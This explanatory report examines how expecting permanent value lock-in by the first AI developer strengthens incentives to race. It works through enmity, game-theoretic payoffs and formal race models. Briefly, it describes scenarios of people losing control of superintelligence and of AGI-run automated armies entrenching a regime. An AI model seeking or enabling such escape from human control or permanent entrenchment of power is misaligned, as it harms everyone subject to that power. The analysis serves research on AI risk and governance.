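# How the belief that the first AI developer will fix the long-run future strengthens the incentive to race

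## What would it mean for the first AI developer to fix the long-run future?

In an AI race, companies or states hurry to build more powerful artificial intelligence because they think it matters who gets there first. Most of the reasons for thinking so, such as profit or military strength, are familiar from other industries. A less familiar reason is that some people expect whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI to be able to decide who governs the world, and by what values, for as long as civilisation lasts. Anyone who believes this will think they have far more to lose by coming second than a company competing only for profit, and may accept more risk to win.

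### The terms

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, has used the term *transformative AI* since 2016 for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, whatever the system itself is like. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is defined by ability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses the term for AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. *Superintelligence* is AI far beyond that, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. Arguments about a race are usually about AGI or superintelligence, though a few writers maintain that AGI is already here.

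A *decisive strategic advantage* is a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. This is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, as reported in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a summary of the relevant chapter of his book. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds two qualifications. Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the period, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since a state with a nuclear arsenal can wreck its rivals without being able to rule them.

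*Value lock-in* is harder to define. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, uses a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Values are locked in at some moment if powerful actors might have ended up with many different values before it, but afterwards hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely ever to adopt any outside it. Laws and institutions can still change as long as the values stay within that set. Values can also be locked in when the people or machines in power are able to change course but never do.

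### Four claims in a chain

The belief that the first developer will fix the future contains four claims, each of which needs the one before it:

1. Someone finishes first, with a real gap between the winner and the rest.
2. The lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The winner uses that advantage to impose its values or its rule.
4. The result is permanent.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same sequence under the name "dominance doctrine". AI takes over AI research, and the leader gets too far ahead for others to catch up. The leader then uses its advantage to develop new weapons and defences, neutralises its opponents, and maintains an order that nobody can challenge. The paper contrasts this with an "extinction doctrine", in which people lose control of superintelligence altogether, and a "replacement doctrine",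 in which AI does much of the work people now do but leaves the balance of power unchanged. The dominance doctrine assumes that the leader can control its own AI, because if it can't, nobody wins the race.

The American atomic bomb shows how finishing first might not give a developer lasting control. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union did not test one until 1949, but it is unclear whether that lead was decisive. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's summary, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly building more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing a great deal of territory, most of its industry and much of its army to Germany, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

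Even if the United States' nuclear lead was decisive, the country did not use it to rule. It proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under a United Nations body, and the Soviet Union refused. So an actor can hold such an advantage and choose not to impose anything.

If the United States had imposed a world government in 1946, the officials in charge would have grown old and died, their successors would have held other opinions, and eventually some American administration would have wanted something different. Forethought says that, in general, no past ruler locked anything in permanently because rulers die, cannot determine the values of the next generation, and cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after their death. Even a ruler who could overcome these limits might choose to give up power.

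### Ordinary technologies have winners too

Being first to develop a technology is often rewarding, which is one reason people readily call it a race. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that Thomas Edison may have won the race for electricity. Edison got rich, but his descendants do not rule the world, the balance of power did not change, and every developed country has electricity today. Karl Benz and Henry Ford profited from the car, and so did Toyota and Tesla much later. It is difficult even to name a winner for the computer, because there were so many steps between Charles Babbage's designs and Bill Gates's software.

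In all these cases the product improved gradually, and others learned how to make it. A country two years behind still had cars, but somewhat worse ones. The first mover got a larger share of a growing market. This is very different from a *winner-take-all* contest, in which the first to finish gets everything of value and the others get nothing or worse.

AI could be fully transformative without giving its first developer control over the long-run future, although people often assume that one implies the other. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that if AI spread through economies as industrial machinery did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage, because other states could also develop and adopt the technology and stay roughly level. The paper argues that AI would give such an advantage only if it increased military capability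 very quickly or discontinuously, and if that increase undermined existing deterrents, especially nuclear ones.

Alexander makes an exception for nuclear weapons because a state almost always either has them or doesn't. When the United States built the atomic bomb, its rivals had only ordinary bombs, whereas when it built stealth bombers, they had planes that were only slightly less stealthy. He thinks AI resembles the stealth bomber unless a system crosses some threshold and then improves itself at enormous speed. He was sceptical of that scenario because computing power often limits progress. People who believe in lock-in mostly think some version of it is likely, for reasons that go back about sixty years.

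### Where the idea came from

The British mathematician Irving John Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in 1965, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". In the passage that *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces, Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The passage does not mention rival builders.

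They come in once one asks what an explosion does to a lead. The philosopher Toby Ord gives the mathematics of the feedback loop. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a common model in which an AI system's capability, A, grows at a rate of kA^r. Here k is a constant and r measures how strongly present capability feeds back into further progress. Imagine a rival on exactly the same curve, six months behind:

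- If r is below 1, the ratio between the leader's capability and the rival's shrinks towards 1, and being first matters less and less.
- If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the ratio stays constant.
- If r is above 1, the curve heads for infinity at a finite date, and the ratio grows without limit as that date approaches. With r = 2, the leader is one and a half times as capable as the rival a year before the date, and seven times as capable a month before it.

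The rival in the last case is still only six months behind, but a six-month lead now gives a larger advantage. This is why Ord writes that self-improving AI would make a winner-take-all dynamic more likely. He does not expect any real system to reach infinity, and he shows that this most extreme kind of growth is harder to get than the usual models suggest, because the time needed for each round of self-improvement would have to shrink towards zero. A lead can still become very large before growth slows.

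Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) asked whether a single AI project would get to dictate the future. As KatjaGrace summarises the argument, leading projects in some past technologies were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Such a gap means little if AI goes slowly from roughly human ability to superintelligence. But if the transition is fast, the runner-up may be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence, even if its own take-off has already begun. Bostrom then asked whether the leader would use its advantage to form a *singleton*, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. He thought a superintelligence would be more likely to do so than a human group in the same position.

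In a reply written for the same summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group with a technical edge still does research more slowly than everyone else put together. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. A team with a larger budget would need a proportionately smaller jump. Anyone who expects a decisive advantage from AI therefore has to explain why AI is an unusual technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a similar doubt in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), citing work on earlier general-purpose technologies which suggests that AI is unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance.

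The fullest popular treatment of permanence is MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022). *What is lock in* paraphrases his definition of lock-in as a situation in which one ideology or value system, or a set of them, takes control of part or all of the world and persists for an extremely long time. One of his examples is ancient China, where many schools of philosophy competed before Confucianism became the state doctrine. AI is relevant because software does not age and can be copied perfectly, which would remove the obstacle that kept every earlier ruler from making their values permanent.

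In a later essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes how this might work. A dominant power could write a constitution and train an AGI to understand it and to have its enforcement as a goal. It would give the AGI authority over a largely automated army and police, store copies of it in several places, and periodically reload the original to check that newer systems had not drifted. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, where today a court has to guess what they meant. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse add that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would let leaders depend on far fewer human supporters. The economist Robin Hanson objected to the 2022 version in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, arguing that cities and nations are also roughly immortal, yet their values change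 all the time.

MacAskill also argued that the world should visibly rule out lock-in to "remove the pressure to get there first" (quoted in Schliesser 2023, *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*). He feared that otherwise there would be a race in which contestants skimp on precautions or use military force to stay ahead. Schliesser, a philosopher, replied that a movement that presumes to legislate for humanity will itself arouse suspicion, however open-minded the values it promotes.

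### Two games and an equilibrium

Whether this pressure produces a race depends on what each side expects of the other. In game theory, a *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. Even so, all the participants may prefer another outcome that none of them can reach by acting alone.

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer neither racing to both racing. The only equilibrium is that both race. In a *trust dilemma*, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only for fear that the other will. Both holding back and both racing are then equilibria, and the difficulty is building enough confidence to settle on the better one. The payoffs in the top row below are Katzke and Futerman's for a trust dilemma, and changing one number turns it into a prisoner's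 dilemma.

| Payoff to one side | Both hold back | It races alone | The other races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust dilemma | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 12 | 0 | 1 |

In the trust dilemma, a state's fear of the other can be expressed as a probability. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability p, then holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better when p is above 1/9, so even a rather distrustful state would hold back. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 2 to 9, p has to be above 1/2 for holding back to be better. The game is still a trust dilemma, but staying out of the race now takes much more trust.

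*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses *Trust* for a broader class of situations, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race but each fears that the other will exploit its restraint. This report uses the two terms in their narrower senses.

### Being true and being believed

People who accept the whole chain of reasoning can still disagree about what to do. In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Holden Karnofsky distinguishes a "competition" frame, which focuses on who will be first to benefit from transformative technology, from a "caution" frame, in which the worst outcomes come from haste. He gives weight to both, but worries that people will favor the competition frame because it is more exciting and pays better.

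Whether the four claims are true depends on technology and politics, but belief in them can affect what people do even if the claims are false. Rendall and colleagues note that fear of a rival's first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis even if the fear were unjustified. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, in which case the claims would not influence those policymakers even if true. Companies and governments act on what they expect and on what they think their rivals expect, so the belief's effect on incentives can be worked out before anyone knows whether the first developer could fix the future.

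## How does expecting lock-in change what there is to win and lose?

An AI race can end in three ways for an actor in it: the actor wins safely, a rival wins safely, or the first powerful system causes a disaster that ruins the result for everyone. V_win, V_lose and V_disaster are the values the actor places on these outcomes. A belief in lock-in can change all three values, and its effect on the incentive to race depends on the resulting differences between them.

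### The win-loss gap

The *win-loss gap* is V_win minus V_lose. Value has no natural unit, so the gap means little until one compares it with something, and the usual yardstick is the difference between winning and disaster:

e = (V_win − V_lose) / (V_win − V_disaster)

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) call this fraction *enmity* (e) in *Racing to the Precipice*, and use it to calculate how much safety each team in a race will give up. They value a team's own safe victory at 1, disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) give an intermediate value in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, e = 0.4, at which a firm regards a rival's win as 40% as bad as disaster.

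"Enmity" is a little misleading as a name, since e can be high without any hatred. Two friendly firms have a high e if whichever comes second will get nothing from the market. Enmity is low even between hostile states if both fear disaster far more than they fear each other.

### A bigger prize or a bigger gap

The size of the stakes alone has no effect on e, though people who expect lock-in often say that the stakes are astronomically large. Suppose an actor values the three outcomes at 100, 80 and 0, so that e is 0.2, and then decides that AI matters a million times more than it had thought. If all three values grow by that factor, e is 20 million divided by 100 million, which is still 0.2. The actor also ranks gambles on the three outcomes in the same order as before.

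Bova and colleagues show this in a model of a windfall clause, under which companies pledge to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. The pledge reduces the value of the prize to the winner and the losers by a common factor, which has no effect on how carefully anyone behaves. It also narrows the gap between winning and losing, and only this makes the race safer. In their formulas, if companies pledge half the profits and regard the donations as 40% as bad as disaster, the common factor cuts the value of the prize by a fifth, and the narrower gap lowers e from, say, 0.8 to 0.5.

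A model from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, leads to a similar conclusion by another route. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe. A country that holds back while the other accelerates still has a chance x of coming first, where x is less than a half. Accelerating is then the better choice whatever the other does if

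(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

A and B affect the condition only through their difference, so prizes of 1,000 and 980 give no more reason to race than prizes of 100 and 80. But if A and B both grow tenfold while c stays the same, the gap also grows tenfold and racing becomes more attractive. The incentive is unchanged only if c, the disaster term, grows tenfold too. Someone who expects the winner to shape a very long future should scale c in this way, because a disaster would destroy that future.

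A prize can also grow for the winner alone. With V_lose at 80 and V_disaster at 0, raising V_win from 100 to 1,000 raises e from 0.2 to 0.92, and raising V_win to a million raises e to 0.99992. The effect is large, and lock-in is one reason to expect that the loser would get no share. But no prize, however large, can raise e above 1 unless the actor considers a rival's victory worse than disaster. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that would take this view but leave them out of their model.

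How much the belief in lock-in strengthens the incentive to race therefore depends mostly on what an actor expects life to be like after a rival has won for good. An actor who expects to share in a vast prize whoever wins has little reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who doubts that a treaty on superintelligence would hold, bases his argument on what would happen to the loser. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his warning that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind".

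Fear of disaster, by contrast, lowers the fraction e. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* sets a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 1 − W and a catastrophe at −C, which makes e equal to W / (1 + C). Even if the winner takes everything (W = 1), e is only 0.5 when a catastrophe is as bad as a win is good (C = 1), and 0.1 when it is nine times as bad (C = 9). The paper's thresholds for when a state should pause depend on W and C only through this ratio.

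### A worked example

The numbers below are made up for illustration. An actor and one rival each decide whether to race, with V_win at 100 and V_disaster at 0. Racing improves the chance of coming first but makes disaster more likely. The last two columns give the actor's average payoff, first if the rival's victory would be tolerable and temporary (V_lose = 80), then if the rival would lock in bad values (V_lose = 20).

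| | Risk of disaster | Actor's chance of winning if there is no disaster | Payoff, no lock-in | Payoff, lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 10% | 50% | 81 | 54 |
| Actor races alone | 20% | 70% | 75.2 | 60.8 |
| Rival races alone | 20% | 30% | 68.8 | 35.2 |
| Both race | 30% | 50% | 63 | 42 |

The first payoff is the average of 100 and 80, which is 90, multiplied by the 90% chance of avoiding disaster. The other payoffs work the same way.

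Without lock-in, the actor does better by holding back whatever the rival does. It gets 81 instead of 75.2 if the rival also holds back, and 68.8 instead of 63 if the rival races. With lock-in, the actor does better by racing. It gets 60.8 instead of 54 if the rival holds back, and 42 instead of 35.2 if the rival also races. If the rival sees things the same way, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both race and get 42 each, although each would have got 54 if both had held back. The technology and the risks are the same in both columns, which differ only in how the actor values a rival's victory.

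An actor switches from holding back to racing when V_lose falls to about 52.4, which corresponds to an e of about 0.48. An actor that is unsure about lock-in can average the two cases, and the average falls to that point at a 46% credence in lock-in, so the actor may race without thinking lock-in likely. It would hold back at 40% and race at 50%, so a fairly small shift in opinion could start a race.

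Different numbers would move the threshold and could make the change less abrupt. If the risk of disaster when both race is 25% instead of 30%, there is a trust dilemma whenever V_lose is between about 52 and 73. As an actor comes to see a rival's victory as worse, it goes from not wanting to race at all, to racing only if it distrusts the rival, to racing regardless.

In the same example, the highest risk of disaster that an actor would accept in order to race alone rises with e. When e is 0, it accepts no more than the 10% it already faces. The limit rises to 14% when e is 0.2, 29% at 0.8, 36% at 1 and 59% at 1.5. When e is 2, the actor would accept any risk short of certainty, because an even chance of winning or losing is then worth no more than disaster. Rendall and colleagues expect that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival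 seems unacceptable, and in this example an official could reach that position by careful calculation.

### If nobody builds

In the example, restraint means building AI more slowly and carefully, and somebody still wins. Restraint could also mean that nobody builds it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* analyses that case and finds that how bad it is to lose does not affect whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A state whose rival has stopped can either keep the world as it is or build AI, which would end in victory or disaster. The rival cannot win in either case, so V_lose does not affect the state's choice.

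V_lose, the value of losing to the rival, affects how much the two sides have to trust each other. In an illustrative version of the post's set-up, the present situation is worth 0, winning is worth 1, disaster is worth −20, and whoever builds superintelligence has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If losing to the rival is worth −1, a state should hold back as long as it is at least 45% confident that the rival will too. If the prospect of lock-in makes losing worth −10, the state needs to be at least 82% confident.

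A terrible V_lose can also make a ban more attractive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a model in which domination by a rival is as bad as nuclear war or a takeover by AI, so e is 1. The paper concedes that this is unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by machines. It notes that treating domination as less bad could make breaking an agreement more tempting in some cases, particularly when the risk of catastrophe is low. A state that starts a race may lose it, and a milder defeat makes that risk easier to accept. By the same reasoning, a state that expects to come second, and fears permanent subjection if it does, has a strong motive to prevent anyone from racing.

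### Why permanence matters

States have lost wars and markets throughout history, and most recovered in some form. Poland lost its statehood in 1795 and regained it in 1918. In a passage on Econlib's *What the Future* (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan points out how briefly even the worst regimes lasted. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich fell in less than thirteen years, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let people in China go back to relatively normal lives.

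Caplan asks whether totalitarian rule is short-lived by nature or whether the world was lucky. If it is short-lived by nature, he thinks it probably shouldn't count as a global catastrophic risk. If the world was lucky, and later rulers could learn to prolong their power indefinitely, he considers it one of the most important risks to prevent. One of his examples ended because other countries defeated it in war, and the other because a leader died. AI that never ages could keep a regime from ending the second way. MacAskill adds, in his Forethought essay on path-dependence, that a single global power could not end the first way, because no outsiders would be left to defeat it.

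*Until the stars burn out*, a LessWrong post on the stakes of lock-in, gives a simple formula for how much this adds. If a locked-in state has a constant chance k of ending in any given year, it will last (1/k) − 1 years on average. The last column below applies a discount rate of 3% a year, so harm counts for less the later it comes.

| Chance per year that the rival's rule ends | Average duration in years | Harm in today's terms, in years of rule |
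|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 11.9 |
| 1% | 99 | 24.8 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 33.2 |
| 0 | unlimited | 33.3 |

To an actor that doesn't discount the future, a regime with a 0.01% chance of ending each year is more than 500 times as bad as one with a 5% chance. To an actor that discounts at 3% a year, the longer-lasting regime is less than three times as bad, and making it last forever would make it almost no worse. Governments and companies normally discount the future. Abraham and colleagues include this in their model by treating the advantage of coming first as a present value.

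The prospect of a thousand years of foreign rule may worry a finance ministry little more than the prospect of a hundred. The ministry would worry about losing the chance to recover within a few decades, and a rival could take that chance away without achieving full lock-in. Much of the fear of being "permanently" behind could therefore remain even if permanent lock-in were proved impossible.

### Three kinds of actor

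The values in the formula depend on what the actor wants. Three actors could agree on every fact about AI and still assign different values if one cares only about himself, another cares about her country, and the third cares equally about everyone who will ever live.

A self-interested head of an AI company who wants a long and comfortable life will probably still be alive and rich if a competitor wins safely, and more money would make little difference to him. Disaster would kill him. His e is therefore low, and he has no reason to care what happens in a thousand years unless he expects to be alive then.

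People who hope superintelligence will save their own lives may still be in a great hurry to see it built. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. He finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. A post on the EA Forum, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, estimates that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. But a rival's superintelligence could save them just as well, so they have a reason to want AI soon but no particular reason to build it themselves.

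Political leaders may be an exception. One commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* thinks most people in charge of superintelligence would produce very good futures in the long term, but that their political enemies would probably fare worst at first. A leader who expects a foreign victory to end in prison or execution has an e close to 1, even if most citizens would live well.

**The patriot** wants her country to be free and prosperous, and she cares about later generations. She would consider foreign rule a great loss even if it brought material comfort, and lock-in makes the loss much greater because her grandchildren could never regain independence. Her e is high against a foreign state and close to zero against another company from her own country. If she works at an American laboratory, she has a reason to race against Chinese laboratories but not against other American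 ones.

Whether her e can exceed 1 depends on how she values survival under occupation. During the Cold War, some Americans said they would rather be dead than red, which implies that e can exceed 1. The concession in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* seems closer to how states behave, since governments facing certain destruction have usually surrendered.

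An **impartial longtermist** gives people who may live in the distant future the same weight as people alive today, and favours no country. A temporary setback matters little to this actor, since a century of bad government takes up only 0.01% of a million-year future. A permanent setback could destroy most of the future's potential value. Of the three actors, this one is the most sensitive to whether a loss is temporary or permanent.

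But the longtermist would also lose all of that future in a disaster, so e can rise or fall. In the worked example, suppose a rival's temporary rule causes no loss (V_lose = 100) and lock-in lowers V_lose to 20. Racing is then worthwhile for the longtermist only if they think lock-in is at least 60% likely, compared with 46% for the original actor. If lock-in lowers V_lose only to 60, racing isn't worthwhile for the longtermist even if lock-in is certain.

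A great deal therefore depends on how much the value of the future varies with who wins. MacAskill thinks it varies dramatically, and that it could matter over the very long run whether the United States or China became dominant after superintelligence. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, he puts the chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10% of what the best feasible futures would. Pessimism about the future in general does not raise e, so it does not strengthen the case for racing. If the longtermist's own side would achieve 10% of the best feasible future and the rival 8%, and disaster is worth nothing, e is only 0.2.

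Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives a reason to expect smaller differences between the futures that different winners would create. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers were aiming at flight. Different winners might likewise reach a good future if they were trying to find one.

The formula sets the value of disaster at zero, but that value is uncertain, and for a longtermist e can depend on a guess about aliens. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that, if people died out and most other mammals survived, another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth. He also gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe if nobody here did. If these successors would do as well as people on average, extinction would lose only about a quarter of the value it seems to. In the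 worked example, an even chance of 100 or 20 is worth 60, so extinction would be worth about 45. A rival's locked-in rule, at 20, would then be worse than extinction, and e would be about 1.45. MacAskill suspects that most readers would think alien or other non-human civilisations worse than a human one, which would lower e again.

Longtermists also disagree about how much it matters which actual rival wins. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be*, a post on the EA Forum, takes a fairly utilitarian view of a future under the Chinese Communist Party. It tentatively predicts fairly high average welfare, but expects such a future to miss most of the value that free debate and further moral progress could bring. One commenter, whose family had a history with the party, was torn and thought he might slightly prefer the Chinese-led future. In the discussion under *China won't win the AI race*,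 another reader objected to the assumption that an American victory would put "democracy" in charge, saying it might just as well entrench whoever held office at the time.

The first of these posts also predicts that China would put less effort into preventing an AI takeover if it led the race. *China won't win the AI race* suggests the opposite, on the grounds that a ruling party preoccupied with keeping power would see a superintelligence as a threat to that power. Both predictions concern how likely a rival's victory is to be safe, whereas e compares one safe victory with another. An actor who thinks its rival is careless has a reason to want to win even if it doesn't mind whose values prevail.

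## Do higher stakes reduce safety in formal race models?

Enmity, or e, is how much an actor minds losing the race compared with how much it minds a disaster. A belief in lock-in usually raises it. Whether higher enmity makes developers less careful depends on what they can gain by being careless. Economists and political scientists have built models of this. Armstrong and colleagues released the best-known model in 2013 and published it in a journal in 2016. Several later models extend it or use its concept of enmity.

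### A race in which precautions cost speed

In this model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
3. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s. With probability 1 − s, it causes a disaster for everyone.

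As before, a team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster, because the other teams never finish. Capabilities range from 0 to μ, so skill counts for more when μ is larger. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which has little effect on who wins if μ is 10 but almost entirely determines the winner if μ is 0.1.

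Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this was close to the real situation, since AI groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All the teams are then in the same position, and in equilibrium they all choose the same s. To find it, imagine that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

- Its chance of finishing first rises by ε/μ. Taking a win from a rival is worth e if the AI works, which happens with probability s, so the team gains εse/μ.
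- It had a 1/n chance of finishing first anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail, by ε. This costs it ε/n.

A team will cut its precautions if the gain is larger than the cost, and add to them if it is smaller. In equilibrium the two are equal, which gives

s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if μ/(en) is more than 1. Once teams have begun to skimp, doubling e halves their safety.

With two teams and μ = 1, the teams take every precaution as long as e is 0.5 or less. If e rises to 1, s falls to 0.5 and half of all races end in disaster. The teams don't lower s further because taking a win from a rival is worth less when everyone's AI is likely to fail, and at some point it no longer justifies the extra risk.

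The result changes if each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. Each team then chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), or complete safety if that is more than 1, so weaker teams take more risk. With two teams and e = 1, a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, while a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses 0.1.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. Overtaking pays if s is more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is at least e. If the top two teams are tied, the winner takes no precautions.

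The formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams with μ = 1:

| What the teams know | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Higher enmity increases the risk in all three rows, but by very different amounts. When teams know only their own capability, most of the risk is already present at e = 0.5. Even at e = 0.01, when the teams hardly care who wins, the formula gives a 34% risk. Each team expects any weaker rival to be even more careless than itself, and would rather win carelessly than let that rival win. Persuading these teams that the prize is not permanent would make the race safer but still dangerous.

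### More teams and more information

Adding teams usually increases the risk. When teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', the benefit of cutting a corner doesn't depend on the number of rivals. But each team's expected harm from its own carelessness shrinks as rivals are added, because it is less likely to win. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is zero with two teams, 33% with three and 60% with five. When capabilities are public, adding teams tends to narrow the gap between the best two, and the risk rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five.

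The exception is a race in which teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. If μ is 5 and e is 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

Information can increase the risk for a similar reason. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is just behind, has more reason to gamble. In this model the race is safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. But once teams know their own capabilities, telling them about each other's can reduce the risk, as it does at e = 0.5 in the table, because a leader that sees it is well ahead can be careful and still expect to win. When skill and enmity are both high, sharing this information increases the risk instead. At μ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is 33% if capabilities are private and 42% if they are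 public.

### How much a small lead matters

In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest score always wins, however narrow its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. Its *decisiveness* parameter (m) determines how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. If m is 2, a state whose score is half a point higher wins 73% of the time. If m is 10, it wins 99% of the time. As m grows towards infinity, the model approaches Armstrong's.

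Decisiveness can matter as much as enmity. For two states that don't know their capabilities, with μ = 1 and e at its maximum of 1, the paper's formula gives these risks:

| Decisiveness (m) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 10 | 42% |
| Unlimited | 50% |

A belief in lock-in can raise m as well as e, since many believers expect self-improving AI to make even a small lead decisive. Both changes reduce safety. But someone who expects the winner to rule permanently could think that the winner will be whoever stumbles on the right idea. This person has a high e but a low m, and in the model has little reason to skimp on safety.

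Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an illustration. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much an extra year's effort would achieve. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the route to a bomb was much clearer, and in 1944 the United States spent 0.4% of its national income on the project. It tested the first bomb in 1945, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues' calculations had shown that this was improbable. The history fits the model, but we can't use it to separate the effect of decisiveness from that of enmity. The United States entered the war in December 1941, so losing to Germany became a much worse prospect at about the same time as the physics became clearer.

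Another case concerns what rivals know about each other's capabilities. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40, and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The model suggests that the United States might have given up if the Soviet Union had been far ahead and had proved it. Instead, the United States believed it was behind, couldn't check, and raced. In the model, publishing capabilities makes a race safer than keeping them private unless decisiveness is high. In one example, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, publishing stops being safer when m reaches about 6.

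The paper also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, which is more realistic for AI because every competitor tests and releases systems during the race. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, each state bears all the disadvantages of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so it takes fewer. For uninformed states with μ = 1 and unlimited decisiveness, the risk of disaster rises from 0% to 25% when e is 0.5, and from 50% to 75% when e is 1.

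### When a laggard gambles

Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, but in a real race a state can also wait until it understands the technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn over time. In each period, a state can wait, use a modest version of the technology, or use the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without risk, which gives states a reason to wait. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and disaster −1.

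Most of the parameters can raise or lower the risk, depending on the others. Raising enmity, however, either increases the risk or leaves it unchanged. A belief in lock-in therefore never makes this race safer, and it most affects a state that is behind but could still win.

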